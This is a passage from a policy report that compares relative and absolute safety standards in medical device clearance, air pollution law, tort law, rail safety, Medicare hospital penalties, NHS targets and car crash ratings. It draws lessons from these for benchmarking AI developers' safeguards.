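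Devices may inherit flaws from their predicates, but these figures could also have other causes. Some kinds of device are hard to make safely whatever their ancestry, and a careless manufacturer may cite its own earlier products as predicates. McCarty (2023), in the sceptical trade-press report *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*, noted that the larger study found no association between recalls and technological differences from the predicate. The study should have found one if large departures from the predicate were the main danger, but devices could still drift through many small changes without such an association.

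The same study found that recalls were slightly less common when even the newest predicate a device cited was old. This is some evidence against critics' claim that outdated predicates are to blame. There has been more time to find faults in an older predicate, and a device that cites one may also have fewer intermediate steps behind it. Either explanation would be a reason to compare a new device with a long-established one rather than the latest one cleared.

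*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* found that the text of recent submissions was about as similar to that of their predicates as in 2003, which suggests that the FDA hasn't relaxed its standard of equivalence. Even under a constant standard, though, small changes can accumulate over a chain of devices, each judged equivalent to its predicate.

### The defence of 510(k) and the attempts to repair it

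The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded in 2011 that 510(k) could not become a test of safety and effectiveness while a device could pass only by matching another that the FDA had already cleared. It recommended that Congress replace the process once the FDA had gathered enough information to design a new one. The committee objected that the available data couldn't show how safe the cleared devices were, but it did not claim that any particular device was unsafe, and it said it saw no public-health crisis. It also accepted that long use in clinics gives some confidence in old devices.

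The FDA replied that it should improve the process rather than abolish it. Supporters of the process pointed to the small number of Class I recalls. Dubin and colleagues later found that 0.8% of cleared devices had a Class I recall, compared with 5.2% of devices with full premarket approval. With time on the market taken into account, approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall.

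These figures show that a fixed requirement to prove safety leaves many faults undiscovered, but not that comparison is the safer test. Devices go through full approval because they are dangerous, and the FDA watches them more closely afterwards. The trials used for full approval are often weak. Dubin and colleagues cite a review in which only 27% of the studies supporting approved cardiovascular devices were randomised. In a later analysis of 193 approved devices, most features of the device and its trials did not predict recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

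The FDA's workload is a better argument for 510(k). In Dubin and colleagues' study, the agency cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year and approved 31 after full review. If every cleared device had needed full approval, the FDA would have had about 90 times as many full reviews to do, many of them for minor changes to familiar products. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who co-wrote the larger *JAMA* study, told Medical Xpress in *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that the route "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance. The Institute of Medicine found no data that could show whether the route helps or hinders innovation.

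Reforms have closed some gaps. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to run follow-up studies (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). It later told them to apply for full approval by May 2016 or withdraw the hips, an order that Informa Pharma Intelligence called the "new reality" for these products. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet an absolute threshold, in the form of performance criteria set by the FDA, instead of testing their device directly against a predicate. In 2023 the FDA also advised manufacturers in draft guidance to avoid predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems.

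The basic comparison remains in use. In July 2026, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) still described 510(k) as the predominant route to the US market, 15 years after the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing it.

### Pollution limits taken from the cleanest plants

Congress turned to a relative benchmark for toxic air pollution because an absolute one had produced few standards. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants to a level that protected public health with an "ample margin of safety". For many carcinogens, nobody could identify a safe level above zero, and a limit of zero could have closed whole industries. In two decades the EPA set standards for only seven substances (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean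 Air Act*).

In 1990 Congress listed about 190 pollutants and told the EPA to set emission limits starting from what plants were already achieving. The limits apply mainly to *major sources*, which can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, an existing plant must do at least as well as the average of "the best performing 12 percent of the existing sources", and a new plant must at least match the best controlled similar source.

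Suppose an industry has 50 plants. The six cleanest emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 units of a pollutant, and the next two emit 8 and 9. Another 21 plants emit 15 units each, 20 emit 25 each, and the dirtiest emits 40. The best-performing 12% are the six cleanest plants, which average 4 units. The table compares a limit of 4 units with limits for existing plants based on other reference points.

| Reference point | Limit | Plants that must cut emissions | Fall in total emissions |
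|---|---|---|---|
| Dirtiest plant | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Average of all plants | 17.9 | 21 | 18% |
| Average of the cleanest 12% | 4 | 46 | 78% |
| Cleanest plant | 2 | 49 | 89% |

All four limits are relative and come from the same plants, but one changes nothing and another removes almost nine-tenths of the pollution. Even two of the six best performers have to improve under the 12% rule, because they emit more than the average of the six. A new plant may emit only 2. If the law worked like 510(k), the new plant's owner could choose any lawful plant for comparison, including the one that emits 40.

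The average of the best-performing plants is only a minimum standard. *Sierra Club v. EPA* (Cetient), a federal appeals court opinion, explains that the EPA sets this floor for each pollutant and then considers whether plants could achieve a stricter limit, when it can take cost into account. The EPA works out each floor separately, and the cleanest plants for mercury may not be the cleanest for acid gases, so perhaps no existing plant meets all the limits at once. Stelling and colleagues' imaginary AI developer was similar, because it combined the best mark on every criterion.

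The EPA estimates that US emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017. This drop is consistent with a demanding rule, but it doesn't measure the rule's effect alone, because the total includes vehicles, which have their own standards, and some factories cut pollution by closing or changing fuel.

Limits based on the best performers may also discourage plants from becoming the best. A company that owns the cleanest plant in the example and ten of the plants emitting 25 has a reason to delay further improvements at the cleanest plant, since they would tighten the limit for the other ten. In an industry of 50 plants with many owners, each owner has little influence on the average, but small industries are more vulnerable. If there are fewer than 30 sources, the agency averages the best five (EPA, 2015). In an industry of only five plants, about the number of leading AI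 developers, the best five would be the whole industry, and each plant would be compared with the ordinary average.

### Which plants count as best

A rule that refers to the best performers leaves room to argue about who they are. FindLaw's copy of *Sierra Club v. EPA* recounts one such dispute. The EPA had started with the best 12% of hazardous waste burners and identified the pollution control technology that the median plant in that group used. It then based the limit on the emissions of the worst-performing plant with the same technology.

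If the six cleanest plants in the example all used one kind of filter, and a plant emitting 15 used it too, this method would have set the limit at 15 instead of 4. The EPA used the method because the same equipment performs differently from one day or site to another, and it wanted a limit that any plant with good equipment could meet. But the court ruled that the law required the minimum standard to match what the best plants actually achieved, even if other plants had difficulty meeting it. In 2007 it struck down limits for brick and ceramics kilns partly for the same reason.

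The EPA also has to decide which plants to compare. The D.C. Circuit (2016) considered challenges to three rules for boilers and incinerators. The EPA had grouped boilers that burned a mixture of fuels with those that burned mainly one, but had left out some of the mixed-fuel boilers when it identified the best performers. The court held that the EPA had to count the emissions of every boiler in a group. In the example, leaving out two of the cleanest plants, those emitting 2 and 3, would raise the limit from 4 to 6.

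Most of these arguments concern measured emissions and a fixed formula, so a court can check whether the EPA followed the law. A court would find it much harder to check which AI developers have the best safeguards, because developers keep many of their safeguards secret.

### The risk left over

If every plant emitted ten times as much, the example's limit would rise from 4 to 40, even though the public would face far more danger. Congress anticipated this problem and required the EPA, eight years after setting a technology-based limit, to assess the *residual risk*, which is the danger from what the plants still emit. The EPA must tighten the limit if the margin of safety is inadequate. The highest lifetime cancer risk it generally accepts for the most exposed person is about one in 10,000. It must also review the available technology every eight years.

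The Act thus returns to an absolute threshold after first applying the relative benchmark. This order lets plants install controls that others have shown to work while scientists argue about what level is safe, and it leaves less pollution for the later residual-risk review to assess. The disadvantage is delay, especially as the EPA has often missed the eight-year deadline and environmental groups have had to sue for the reviews. A review that late would be of little use for hazards that could cause irreversible harm within a few years.

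The 510(k) route has no equivalent second step that applies to every device. The FDA can order studies after a product reaches the market, as it did for metal hips, but cleared devices face fewer controls at that stage than approved ones.

### Tugs without radios

Courts face the same question when a company sued over an accident argues that it took the same precautions as everyone else in its business. A judge must then decide whether those precautions were enough. American lawyers still cite Judge Learned Hand's answer in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs.

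In March 1928 the tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two barges off New Jersey. Radio weather forecasts had warned of stronger winds, but neither tug had a working receiver, and the only sets on board were the masters' own. The cargo's owners argued that with proper radios the tugs would have taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour wall on their route.

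Hand found that only one towing line routinely supplied its tugs with radios, and asked whether the other lines could cite each other's practice as a defense. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must ultimately decide what care is required. Hand held the tugs liable because a good receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers. The barges' owner was also partly at fault because its barges were not fit for a March gale.

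The decision broke less with custom than its most famous passage suggests. LexPlug's *The T.J. Hooper* reports that the trial court had heard that about 90% of coastwise tugs carried a radio of some kind, often the master's own. Hand found no settled custom, since some tugs had proper sets and others didn't. He reasoned that if some companies had thought a radio necessary, they were right and "the others too slack".

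Hand also used other tugs' conduct as evidence. Four tows on the same route had gone behind the breakwater that day after a milder forecast, which helped persuade the court that a prudent master would have done the same. Under this approach, a court can rely on careful peers' conduct to establish that a precaution is reasonable, without excusing a defendant who omitted it because careless peers did too. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company that had dropped a safeguard because a competitor lacked it. But it could do so only after someone had suffered harm and sued, and a ruling that depends on the cost of a particular device gives other companies limited guidance.

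### The railway that must be at least as good

European rail safety shows how a regulator can compare new systems with old ones and still guard against drift. This principle is often called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Since 2003, French law has applied a version called GAME ("globally at least equivalent") to urban public transport on rails or other guideways. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French state's technical service for such transport, explains how an operator can satisfy GAME for a new metro or tram line.

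An operator must first obey any specific regulations. Where recognised technical standards exist, it can show that it meets them. If none apply, it can compare its system with an existing one. If no suitable system exists, as with a new invention, it must analyse the risks directly. The 510(k) route starts with the comparison to an existing system.

The guide also requires the reference system to have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and to be comparable in function and operating conditions. It should preferably be a recent system, and the operator must identify where it falls short of current technical standards and correct or justify each shortfall. Showing equivalence to an unsafe system doesn't entitle an operator to open a new line.

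Under conditions like these, DePuy's chain of comparisons for the ASR XL would have had to include enough use in patients to reveal problems, and a recalled hip could not have served as a reference. DePuy would also have had to show that the whole implant worked, because under the French guide, proving each subsystem safe is not enough to prove the system safe.

The word "globally" lets an operator offset a weakness in one part of the design with a strength in another, but the guide limits such trade-offs. An operator can't offset a greater risk of derailment, which could kill many people at once, with fewer accidents to individual pedestrians. It also can't count the lives saved when drivers switch to the tram. The guide says that this would inevitably lower safety standards, because almost any tram looks safe compared with road traffic. AI scorecards that average their grades don't limit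 trade-offs in this way.

The guide isn't binding, and it contains no accident figures to show how well the principle works. Its safeguards also rely on experience that new technology lacks. A tram line runs for decades, so two years is a short trial. Two years of using an AI model would be poor evidence about the dangers of a much more capable successor.

### Who has to improve

The reference point determines which firms a relative standard pushes to improve. In the pollution example, the limit was based on the cleanest 12% of plants, and 46 of the 50 plants had to improve to meet it. A new medical device needs only to match one already for sale, so the rule itself gives manufacturers no reason to make the new device better, and devices already on the market can stay as they are. Like the device rule, GAME aims to prevent decline, but it requires more of new systems as technical standards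 rise.

It also matters who chooses the comparison. A device manufacturer picks the predicate devices its product is compared with, while the EPA has to use the best performers and can be challenged in court if it leaves some out. An AI company that invokes its own competitor clause is more like the manufacturer, because it chooses the rival and judges the evidence. FAR.AI's minimum standard is closer to the pollution rule, because an outside body builds it from defences that already work. Only the pollution law requires a review, eight years later, of whether matching the best performers was safe enough.

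## Hospitals and nursing homes graded against each other

Medicare compares American hospitals by what happens to their patients, whereas medical device and pollution law mostly compare products and equipment. Medicare pays less to hospitals that do worse than their peers. The agency that runs Medicare also gives nursing homes star ratings that depend partly on how they rank against each other. In the early 2000s, England's National Health Service (NHS) instead graded hospitals and ambulance services mainly against fixed targets.

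### A penalty for readmissions

Almost a fifth of Medicare patients used to return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. Hospitals could prevent some of these readmissions by arranging follow-up visits or checking patients' medicines. They had little financial reason to do so, because Medicare paid them for each readmission.

In 2010 Congress created a programme that cuts Medicare payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. The cuts began in October 2012, and the programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It now also covers chronic lung disease, bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements, according to *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

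The expected number is how many readmissions a hospital would have if it performed at the national average with its own mix of patients. MedPAC's *Refining the hospital readmissions reduction program* (2013), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, simplifies the formula to:

*penalty = payment per admission × excess readmissions ÷ national readmission rate*

Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients with a condition for which the national readmission rate is 20%. It would be expected to have 20 readmissions but has 24. Medicare moves each hospital's result towards the national average to allow for luck, so it might count an excess of 2 instead of 4. At $10,000 per admission, the excess costs $20,000. Medicare then divides this by the 20% national rate, which makes the penalty $100,000.

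If every hospital then cuts its readmissions by a tenth, the national rate falls to 18% and this hospital's excess falls to 1.8. The penalty is still $100,000 ($18,000 divided by 18%), and it would be the same even if every hospital halved its readmissions.

Some people in the industry thought the division by the national rate was a drafting mistake. The division makes the penalty large enough to matter to a hospital, which loses the profit on each readmission it prevents. But it also makes penalties heaviest for the conditions and procedures with the lowest readmission rates. For 2015, MedPAC estimated net penalties of $135 million for hip and knee replacements, whose readmissions cost $110 million, and $66 million for chronic lung disease, whose readmissions cost $475 million. CMS caps a hospital's total penalty at 3% of its base payments.

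MedPAC had other objections to the moving average. A hospital can't know its target in advance, because the target depends on how other hospitals perform over the same period. Its penalty is larger if the others improve faster, so it has a reason to keep successful methods to itself. A hospital with a very high rate may also see no way to gain on the others and accept the penalty, like the weaker firm in an uneven tournament.

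As an alternative, MedPAC simulated a fixed target for all conditions, set at a rate that the best 40% of hospitals had already reached. If no hospital improved, the average penalty would be 0.48% of operating payments. If every hospital cut readmissions by a tenth, the average would fall to 0.2%, and most hospitals would pay nothing. Under the existing formula, hospitals slightly worse than the middle of the range would pay about 0.34% in either case. The simulation assumed the improvement, so it can't show whether hospitals would try harder under a fixed target.

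The choice of peers caused a separate dispute. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* found that hospitals serving many poor patients had reduced readmissions at least as much as others, but Medicare penalised a larger share of them in every year from 2013 to 2016 because the formula rewards low rates, not improvement. CMS now compares each hospital with the median of a group that treats a similar share of Medicare patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the average penalty in fiscal 2026 was 0.33% for hospitals with the most such patients and 0.35% for those with the fewest. The new comparison is fairer to hospitals, but it also sets an easier standard for a group if care is worse throughout it.

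### Did patients really return less often?

Unplanned readmissions fell from 16.7% of Medicare hospital stays in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016, according to MedPAC, which credits the programme. Other researchers think much of the fall came from changes in how hospitals classified patients.

A hospital can keep a patient "under observation", which officially counts as outpatient care even if the patient is in an ordinary ward. Under the programme's rules, an observation stay is neither an admission nor a readmission. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) examined 8.9 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2015, with and without observation stays, and compared the three conditions that carried penalties from the start with others that did not.

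| Stays counted | Change in readmission rate, penalised conditions | Change, other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient only | −1.48 points | −1.13 points | −0.35 points |
| Inpatient and observation | −0.66 points | −0.76 points | +0.10 points (could be chance) |

When observation stays are counted, the fall in readmissions shrinks by more than half, and readmissions for the penalised conditions fell no faster than those for other conditions. This comparison could hide a real effect if hospitals improved discharge planning for all patients. But readmissions fell further at hospitals exempt from the programme than at those it covered, and Sabbatini and colleagues cite a similar fall in Canada, which had no such programme. A general trend therefore probably explains much of the decline.

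The growth of observation stays may have had causes other than gaming. Medicare's auditors had begun refusing to pay for short admissions, which gave hospitals another reason to use observation, and its use also grew for conditions that carried no penalty. MedPAC (2018) concluded that observation stays offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions. Sabbatini and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted observation stays after a patient's discharge but not those that replaced the original admission. That difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because in their own data readmissions fell only 0.72 points even on the narrower count.

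Hospitals also began recording more illnesses. In 2011 CMS let them list up to 25 diagnoses on a claim instead of 9, so their patients looked sicker on paper. This raised the expected number of readmissions, so rates adjusted for patients' health fell without any improvement in care. According to studies cited by Sabbatini and colleagues, the change accounted for half to two-thirds of the fall after the programme was announced. MedPAC accepts that coding contributed but argues that admitted patients really were sicker, because hospitals had stopped admitting many milder cases. Pneumonia admissions per person, for example, fell by 21.9% between 2010 and 2017.

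Recording more diagnoses lowers a hospital's penalty only if it records more than its peers do. If every hospital records more, none gains on the others, so the comparison protects Medicare from paying for the exaggeration they share. But that exaggeration still makes the national trend, and therefore the programme, look better than it is.

The most serious accusation is that hospitals avoided penalties by turning away patients who needed to be readmitted, and that some of those patients died. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) studied 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. Among heart failure patients, the death rate in the 30 days after discharge had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement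 and a further 0.52 after penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before, but deaths after heart attacks did not. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted.

However, Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of *admission*. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found from monthly rates that heart failure deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007, and that the trend did not change significantly when Congress announced the programme or when penalties began. The programme may have harmed some patients, but the evidence doesn't establish that it caused deaths.

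MedPAC still considers the programme a success, though it has long thought the incentive to reduce readmissions is too large compared with the incentive to keep patients alive. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) expands the programme to include sepsis, with two years of confidential results before sepsis affects payments in fiscal 2030.

### A penalty for the worst quarter

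Since October 2014, another programme has cut Medicare payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that score worst on harm to patients during their stay. The harms listed in CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* include pressure ulcers, falls that break bones, and several kinds of infection. The score is also relative, because CMS converts each result into a distance from the average hospital's before combining them.

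A simplified example with four invented hospitals shows what happens when all of them improve. The figures are infections per 1,000 patients.

| Hospital | Year 1 | Year 2 | Pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | Neither year |
| B | 6 | 4 | Neither year |
| C | 8 | 7 | Year 2 |
| D | 10 | 5 | Year 1 |

Hospital C avoids a penalty with 8 infections in the first year but is penalised with 7 in the second, because D now has fewer. A fixed limit of 9 would have penalised D in the first year and nobody in the second. On the other hand, D had a good reason to halve its infections, and C now has a reason to reduce its own further. The fixed limit would have given C no such reason in either year.

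A hospital just inside the worst quarter receives the same penalty as the worst hospital in the country. As with any pass mark, hospitals far from the cutoff have little to gain from a small improvement.

There is little sign that the penalty has made hospitals safer. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, which count towards the score, with infections after operations that don't. The programme had no significant effect on either. But the data ended in September 2015, only a year after penalties began, and the two operations account for a small part of the score.

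*Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar change in the wider evidence. Early evaluations reported fewer hospital-acquired conditions, but later studies found no clear link between receiving the penalty and the quality of care. The paper suggests that frequent changes to the scoring may be partly responsible. If a new formula can move a hospital into the worst quarter, the penalty is a poor signal of whether its care has deteriorated.

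The best argument for the programme is that it keeps pressure on the worst performers without anyone having to agree on an acceptable number of infections. Most people would say the right number is zero, which no large hospital could guarantee. But MedPAC (2019) criticised the use of "tournament models" when Medicare could set clear targets in advance. Its *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2019) recommended that Congress replace the hospital programmes with one that scores every hospital against the same absolute targets. Both programmes remain in place, and CMS made no changes to the worst-quarter penalty for fiscal 2027.

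### Nursing home stars

CMS has published report cards on nursing homes since 1998. In 2008 it condensed them into ratings of one to five stars, partly because people can choose badly when they have too much information, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*. Each home gets an overall rating and separate ratings for inspections, staffing and residents' health.

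A nursing home's overall rating starts with how its inspection results rank within its state. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* explains that staffing and residents' health can each raise or lower that rating by only one star. CMS has long given five stars for inspections to the best 10% of homes in each state and one star to the worst 20%. A home can therefore gain a star because other homes in the state got worse, and two homes with identical inspection results can get different ratings in different states.

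Ranking nursing homes only against others in their state has the advantage of removing any differences in how strictly states inspect, but it also removes any real differences in quality between states. A family choosing between two homes in the same state loses little, but a family looking in two states could choose the worse home because it has more stars. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* found that rates of potentially preventable hospital visits varied widely both between and within states, and were only weakly linked to the stars.

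Part of the rating also relied on staffing figures that nursing homes reported themselves at the time of an inspection, so a home could exaggerate its numbers or bring in extra workers for the reporting period. Since 2017, homes have had to submit daily figures from payroll records, according to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*. These figures give the hours each person worked each day, including contract staff (*Daily Variation in Nursing Home Staffing and Its Association With Quality Measures*).

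CMS began publishing staffing measures based on the payroll data in spring 2018. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) used the data to study about 15,650 homes and found an average of 3.85 hours of staff time per resident per day. Total staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. Even an accurate average reported at inspection time would have hidden that gap, so these figures don't show how much homes had exaggerated. Homes with better inspection ratings also had more staff, which suggests that both measures reflect real differences between homes.

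The payroll records made false staffing figures harder to submit and gave CMS more to measure. In July 2022, CMS made major changes to the staffing rating. But *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* found that CMS's turnover measures miss a growing number of short-term workers. Much of the data on residents' health also still comes from the homes' own assessments.

### Targets and terror in England

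From 2001 until the mid-2000s, the British government rated each NHS trust in England, such as a hospital or ambulance service, from zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, and a few of them mattered most. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the system "targets and terror".

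In principle, every trust could meet the key targets. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share of patients who waited longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were using emergency departments. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. That target had existed since 1996 but achieved little until managers had something to lose by missing it, and some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After it began to count towards star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70% within a year.

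The health services of Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland were similar to England's, but their governments didn't publish such ratings, concentrate on a few key targets, or link results directly to rewards and sanctions. In March 2003, according to official figures, almost no patients on English waiting lists had waited more than a year for a planned admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and waits there had not generally improved.

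This is good evidence that the English system reduced waiting times, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fixed targets. England also published its trusts' star ratings side by side and threatened their managers' jobs, and a ranking with equally serious consequences might have reduced waits too.

The improvement was also smaller than it looked. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Spot checks of waiting lists at 41 trusts found errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Still, misreporting on that scale could hardly explain why year-long waits nearly disappeared, and government auditors found that patients were more satisfied when they spent less time in emergency departments. Bevan and Hood said they didn't know how much of the reported improvement was genuine.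 The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted on an LSE page about Bevan's research, later judged that English waits fell "sharply and steadily".

### Just inside the limit

If an ambulance trust records its response times honestly, the number of arrivals falls gradually as the times get longer, with no sudden drop after eight minutes. A health inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show an example in which the number of arrivals spikes at eight minutes, and conclude that someone had probably reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes.

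Emergency departments had a similar but less dramatic peak at four hours. Staff can produce such a peak without lying, by hurrying to treat a patient who has waited three hours and 50 minutes. That patient benefits, but a sicker one who arrived later may have to wait.

Some trusts changed what they counted. A few hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of entering. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Hospitals also had to find emergency admissions a bed within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Ambulance trusts decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

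A time limit also gives an organisation little reason to help people it can't reach in time. There were strong allegations that some ambulance trusts moved their stations from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. A rural patient who waited 30 minutes counted as one missed call, the same as a patient who waited nine. Once a trust reached 75% of calls in time, further improvement didn't count towards that target.

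### Ranking, thresholds and self-reports

Replacing Medicare's rankings with fixed targets would remove some of their faults. Hospital C would no longer pay a penalty after improving, and hospitals could share good methods without making their own results look worse. But hospitals would know exactly what result they had to reach, and when English trusts had fixed targets, their results clustered just inside them.

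The worst-quarter penalty also has a cutoff, and hospitals on the wrong side of it lose 1% of their Medicare payments. Hospitals can't easily aim to just clear the cutoff because they don't know where it will fall until everyone's results are in. MedPAC objects to this uncertainty because it makes planning harder, but Bevan and Hood recommend some uncertainty to limit gaming. A regulator could address both concerns by announcing the target in advance without revealing when or exactly how it will check performance.

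Self-reported data can distort both fixed-target scores and rankings, but in a ranking, exaggeration by some organisations also hurts the honest ones. An ambulance service that records its times truthfully still meets a fixed target if it is fast enough, whatever other services report. A truthful hospital may fall into the worst quarter of a ranking without having changed. Five of the six measures in Medicare's worst-quarter scheme use infection data that hospitals report, so a hospital that looks harder for infections could also lose ground to one that looks less carefully. Scorecards that rely on AI companies' own answers put honest companies at the same disadvantage.

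Other distortions occur because a score covers only part of what matters. One English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Ranking hospitals by how quickly they saw new patients would have created the same incentive. A trust could also have three stars and a dangerously poor clinical service. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult intensive care.

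Independent checks would help under either system, but a government that wants to announce good results has little reason to pay for them. Bevan and Hood described an "audit hole" in the NHS, which had many inspectors but no systematic audit of the data behind the star ratings. Most evidence of gaming was found by chance or through separate inquiries. They recommended regular data audits and random visits, partly because staff often tell visiting inspectors about problems missing from the data.

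## Crash-test ratings for cars

Car safety organisations depend less on self-reported data than hospital regulators do, because they can crash the cars themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, has run crash tests since 1995. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), backed by several governments and by motoring, consumer and insurance groups, published its first results in 1997. Both publish their test procedures and the results a car needs for each grade, and then publish the grades of competing models.

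In a typical IIHS frontal test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with a dummy in the driver's seat. Engineers measure how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin, how badly it would injure a person, and how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Every model that meets a list of requirements across several tests also earns one of two awards, Top Safety Pick or the more demanding Top Safety Pick+.

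Euro NCAP awards cars up to five stars. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car gets a percentage score in each of four stages: Safe Driving (such as detecting a distracted driver), Crash Avoidance (such as automatic braking), Crash Protection, and Post-Crash Safety (such as doors that rescuers can open). Once the rules are fully in force, five stars will require 80% in every stage, and each lower star will require 10 points less. A car can use up to 5 spare points from one stage to help a neighbouring one, but it can't otherwise make up for a weak stage with a strong one. The AI Safety Index, by contrast, averages its grades, so a company can make up for a weak grade with a strong one.

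### A fixed standard that rises

Neither organisation limits how many cars can earn the top grade, and a car keeps its grade when a rival improves. The criteria are therefore absolute thresholds in any one year. Over a longer period they also depend on how other cars perform, because the testers raise them once most cars pass, but they don't fall when other cars do worse. If every manufacturer built less safe cars next year, all of them would lose stars, whereas Medicare's readmission penalties would hardly change if every hospital got worse together.

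The incentive to meet the standard comes from competition. A car with no stars can still be sold legally, so manufacturers pursue stars mainly because they expect buyers to want them. The evidence for this in the trade press is fairly thin. WardsAuto (2026) mentions dealer surveys suggesting that good ratings can increase sales. Manufacturers' attitudes have changed. According to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), many of them openly resisted independent testing in 1996, saying that meeting such expectations was neither practical nor affordable.

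Having several grades also partly solves a problem with a single pass mark, which gives a firm far below it little reason to try. The maker of a two-star car may have no hope of five stars but could still reach three.

Car buyers care about airbags, but less about how badly their car would injure a pedestrian. Euro NCAP includes both in the same rating. Protection for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users provides 20 of the 100 points for Crash Protection, and a car needs at least 10 of those 20 before it can earn any points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. A manufacturer that wants five stars to attract drivers therefore has to protect other people too. An AI rating could similarly combine reliability, which customers want, with safeguards against weapons misuse, which mostly protect everyone else.

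### Ratings and deaths on the road

IIHS researchers have compared several of the ratings with deaths in real crashes. The table shows how much lower a driver's risk of death was in better-rated vehicles than in vehicles rated poor.

| Test and year introduced | Crashes studied | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front, 1995 | Head-on, between good and poor vehicles of the same type | 74% | – | – |
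| Side, 2003 | Side impacts | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Small overlap front, 2012 | All frontal crashes | 12% | 11% | 5% (could be chance) |

The 74% comes from a 2005 study by Charles Farmer and refers to the odds of death. When Farmer included every kind of crash between such vehicles, the difference shrank to 34% and could have been due to chance. The side-impact figures are from *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011). For the small-overlap figures, researchers divided driver deaths by the number of frontal crashes that police reported from 2012 to 2020, and adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for driver demographics. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include many crashes that the test doesn't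 represent. The benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger than 12%.

Some of these differences may reflect who buys well-rated cars. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) found that people in worse-rated vehicles wore seat belts less often. The study therefore analysed belted and unbelted people separately, and estimated that improvements in five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024.

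An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose cars rated good have half the death rate of other cars, and their share of the cars on the road rises from 10% to 90%. If 1,100 people die in a year, 1,900 would have died had the share stayed at 10%, so the estimate is 800 lives saved. But this assumes the tests caused the whole rise. If the share would have reached 50% without them, 1,500 people would have died, so the tests saved only 400 lives.

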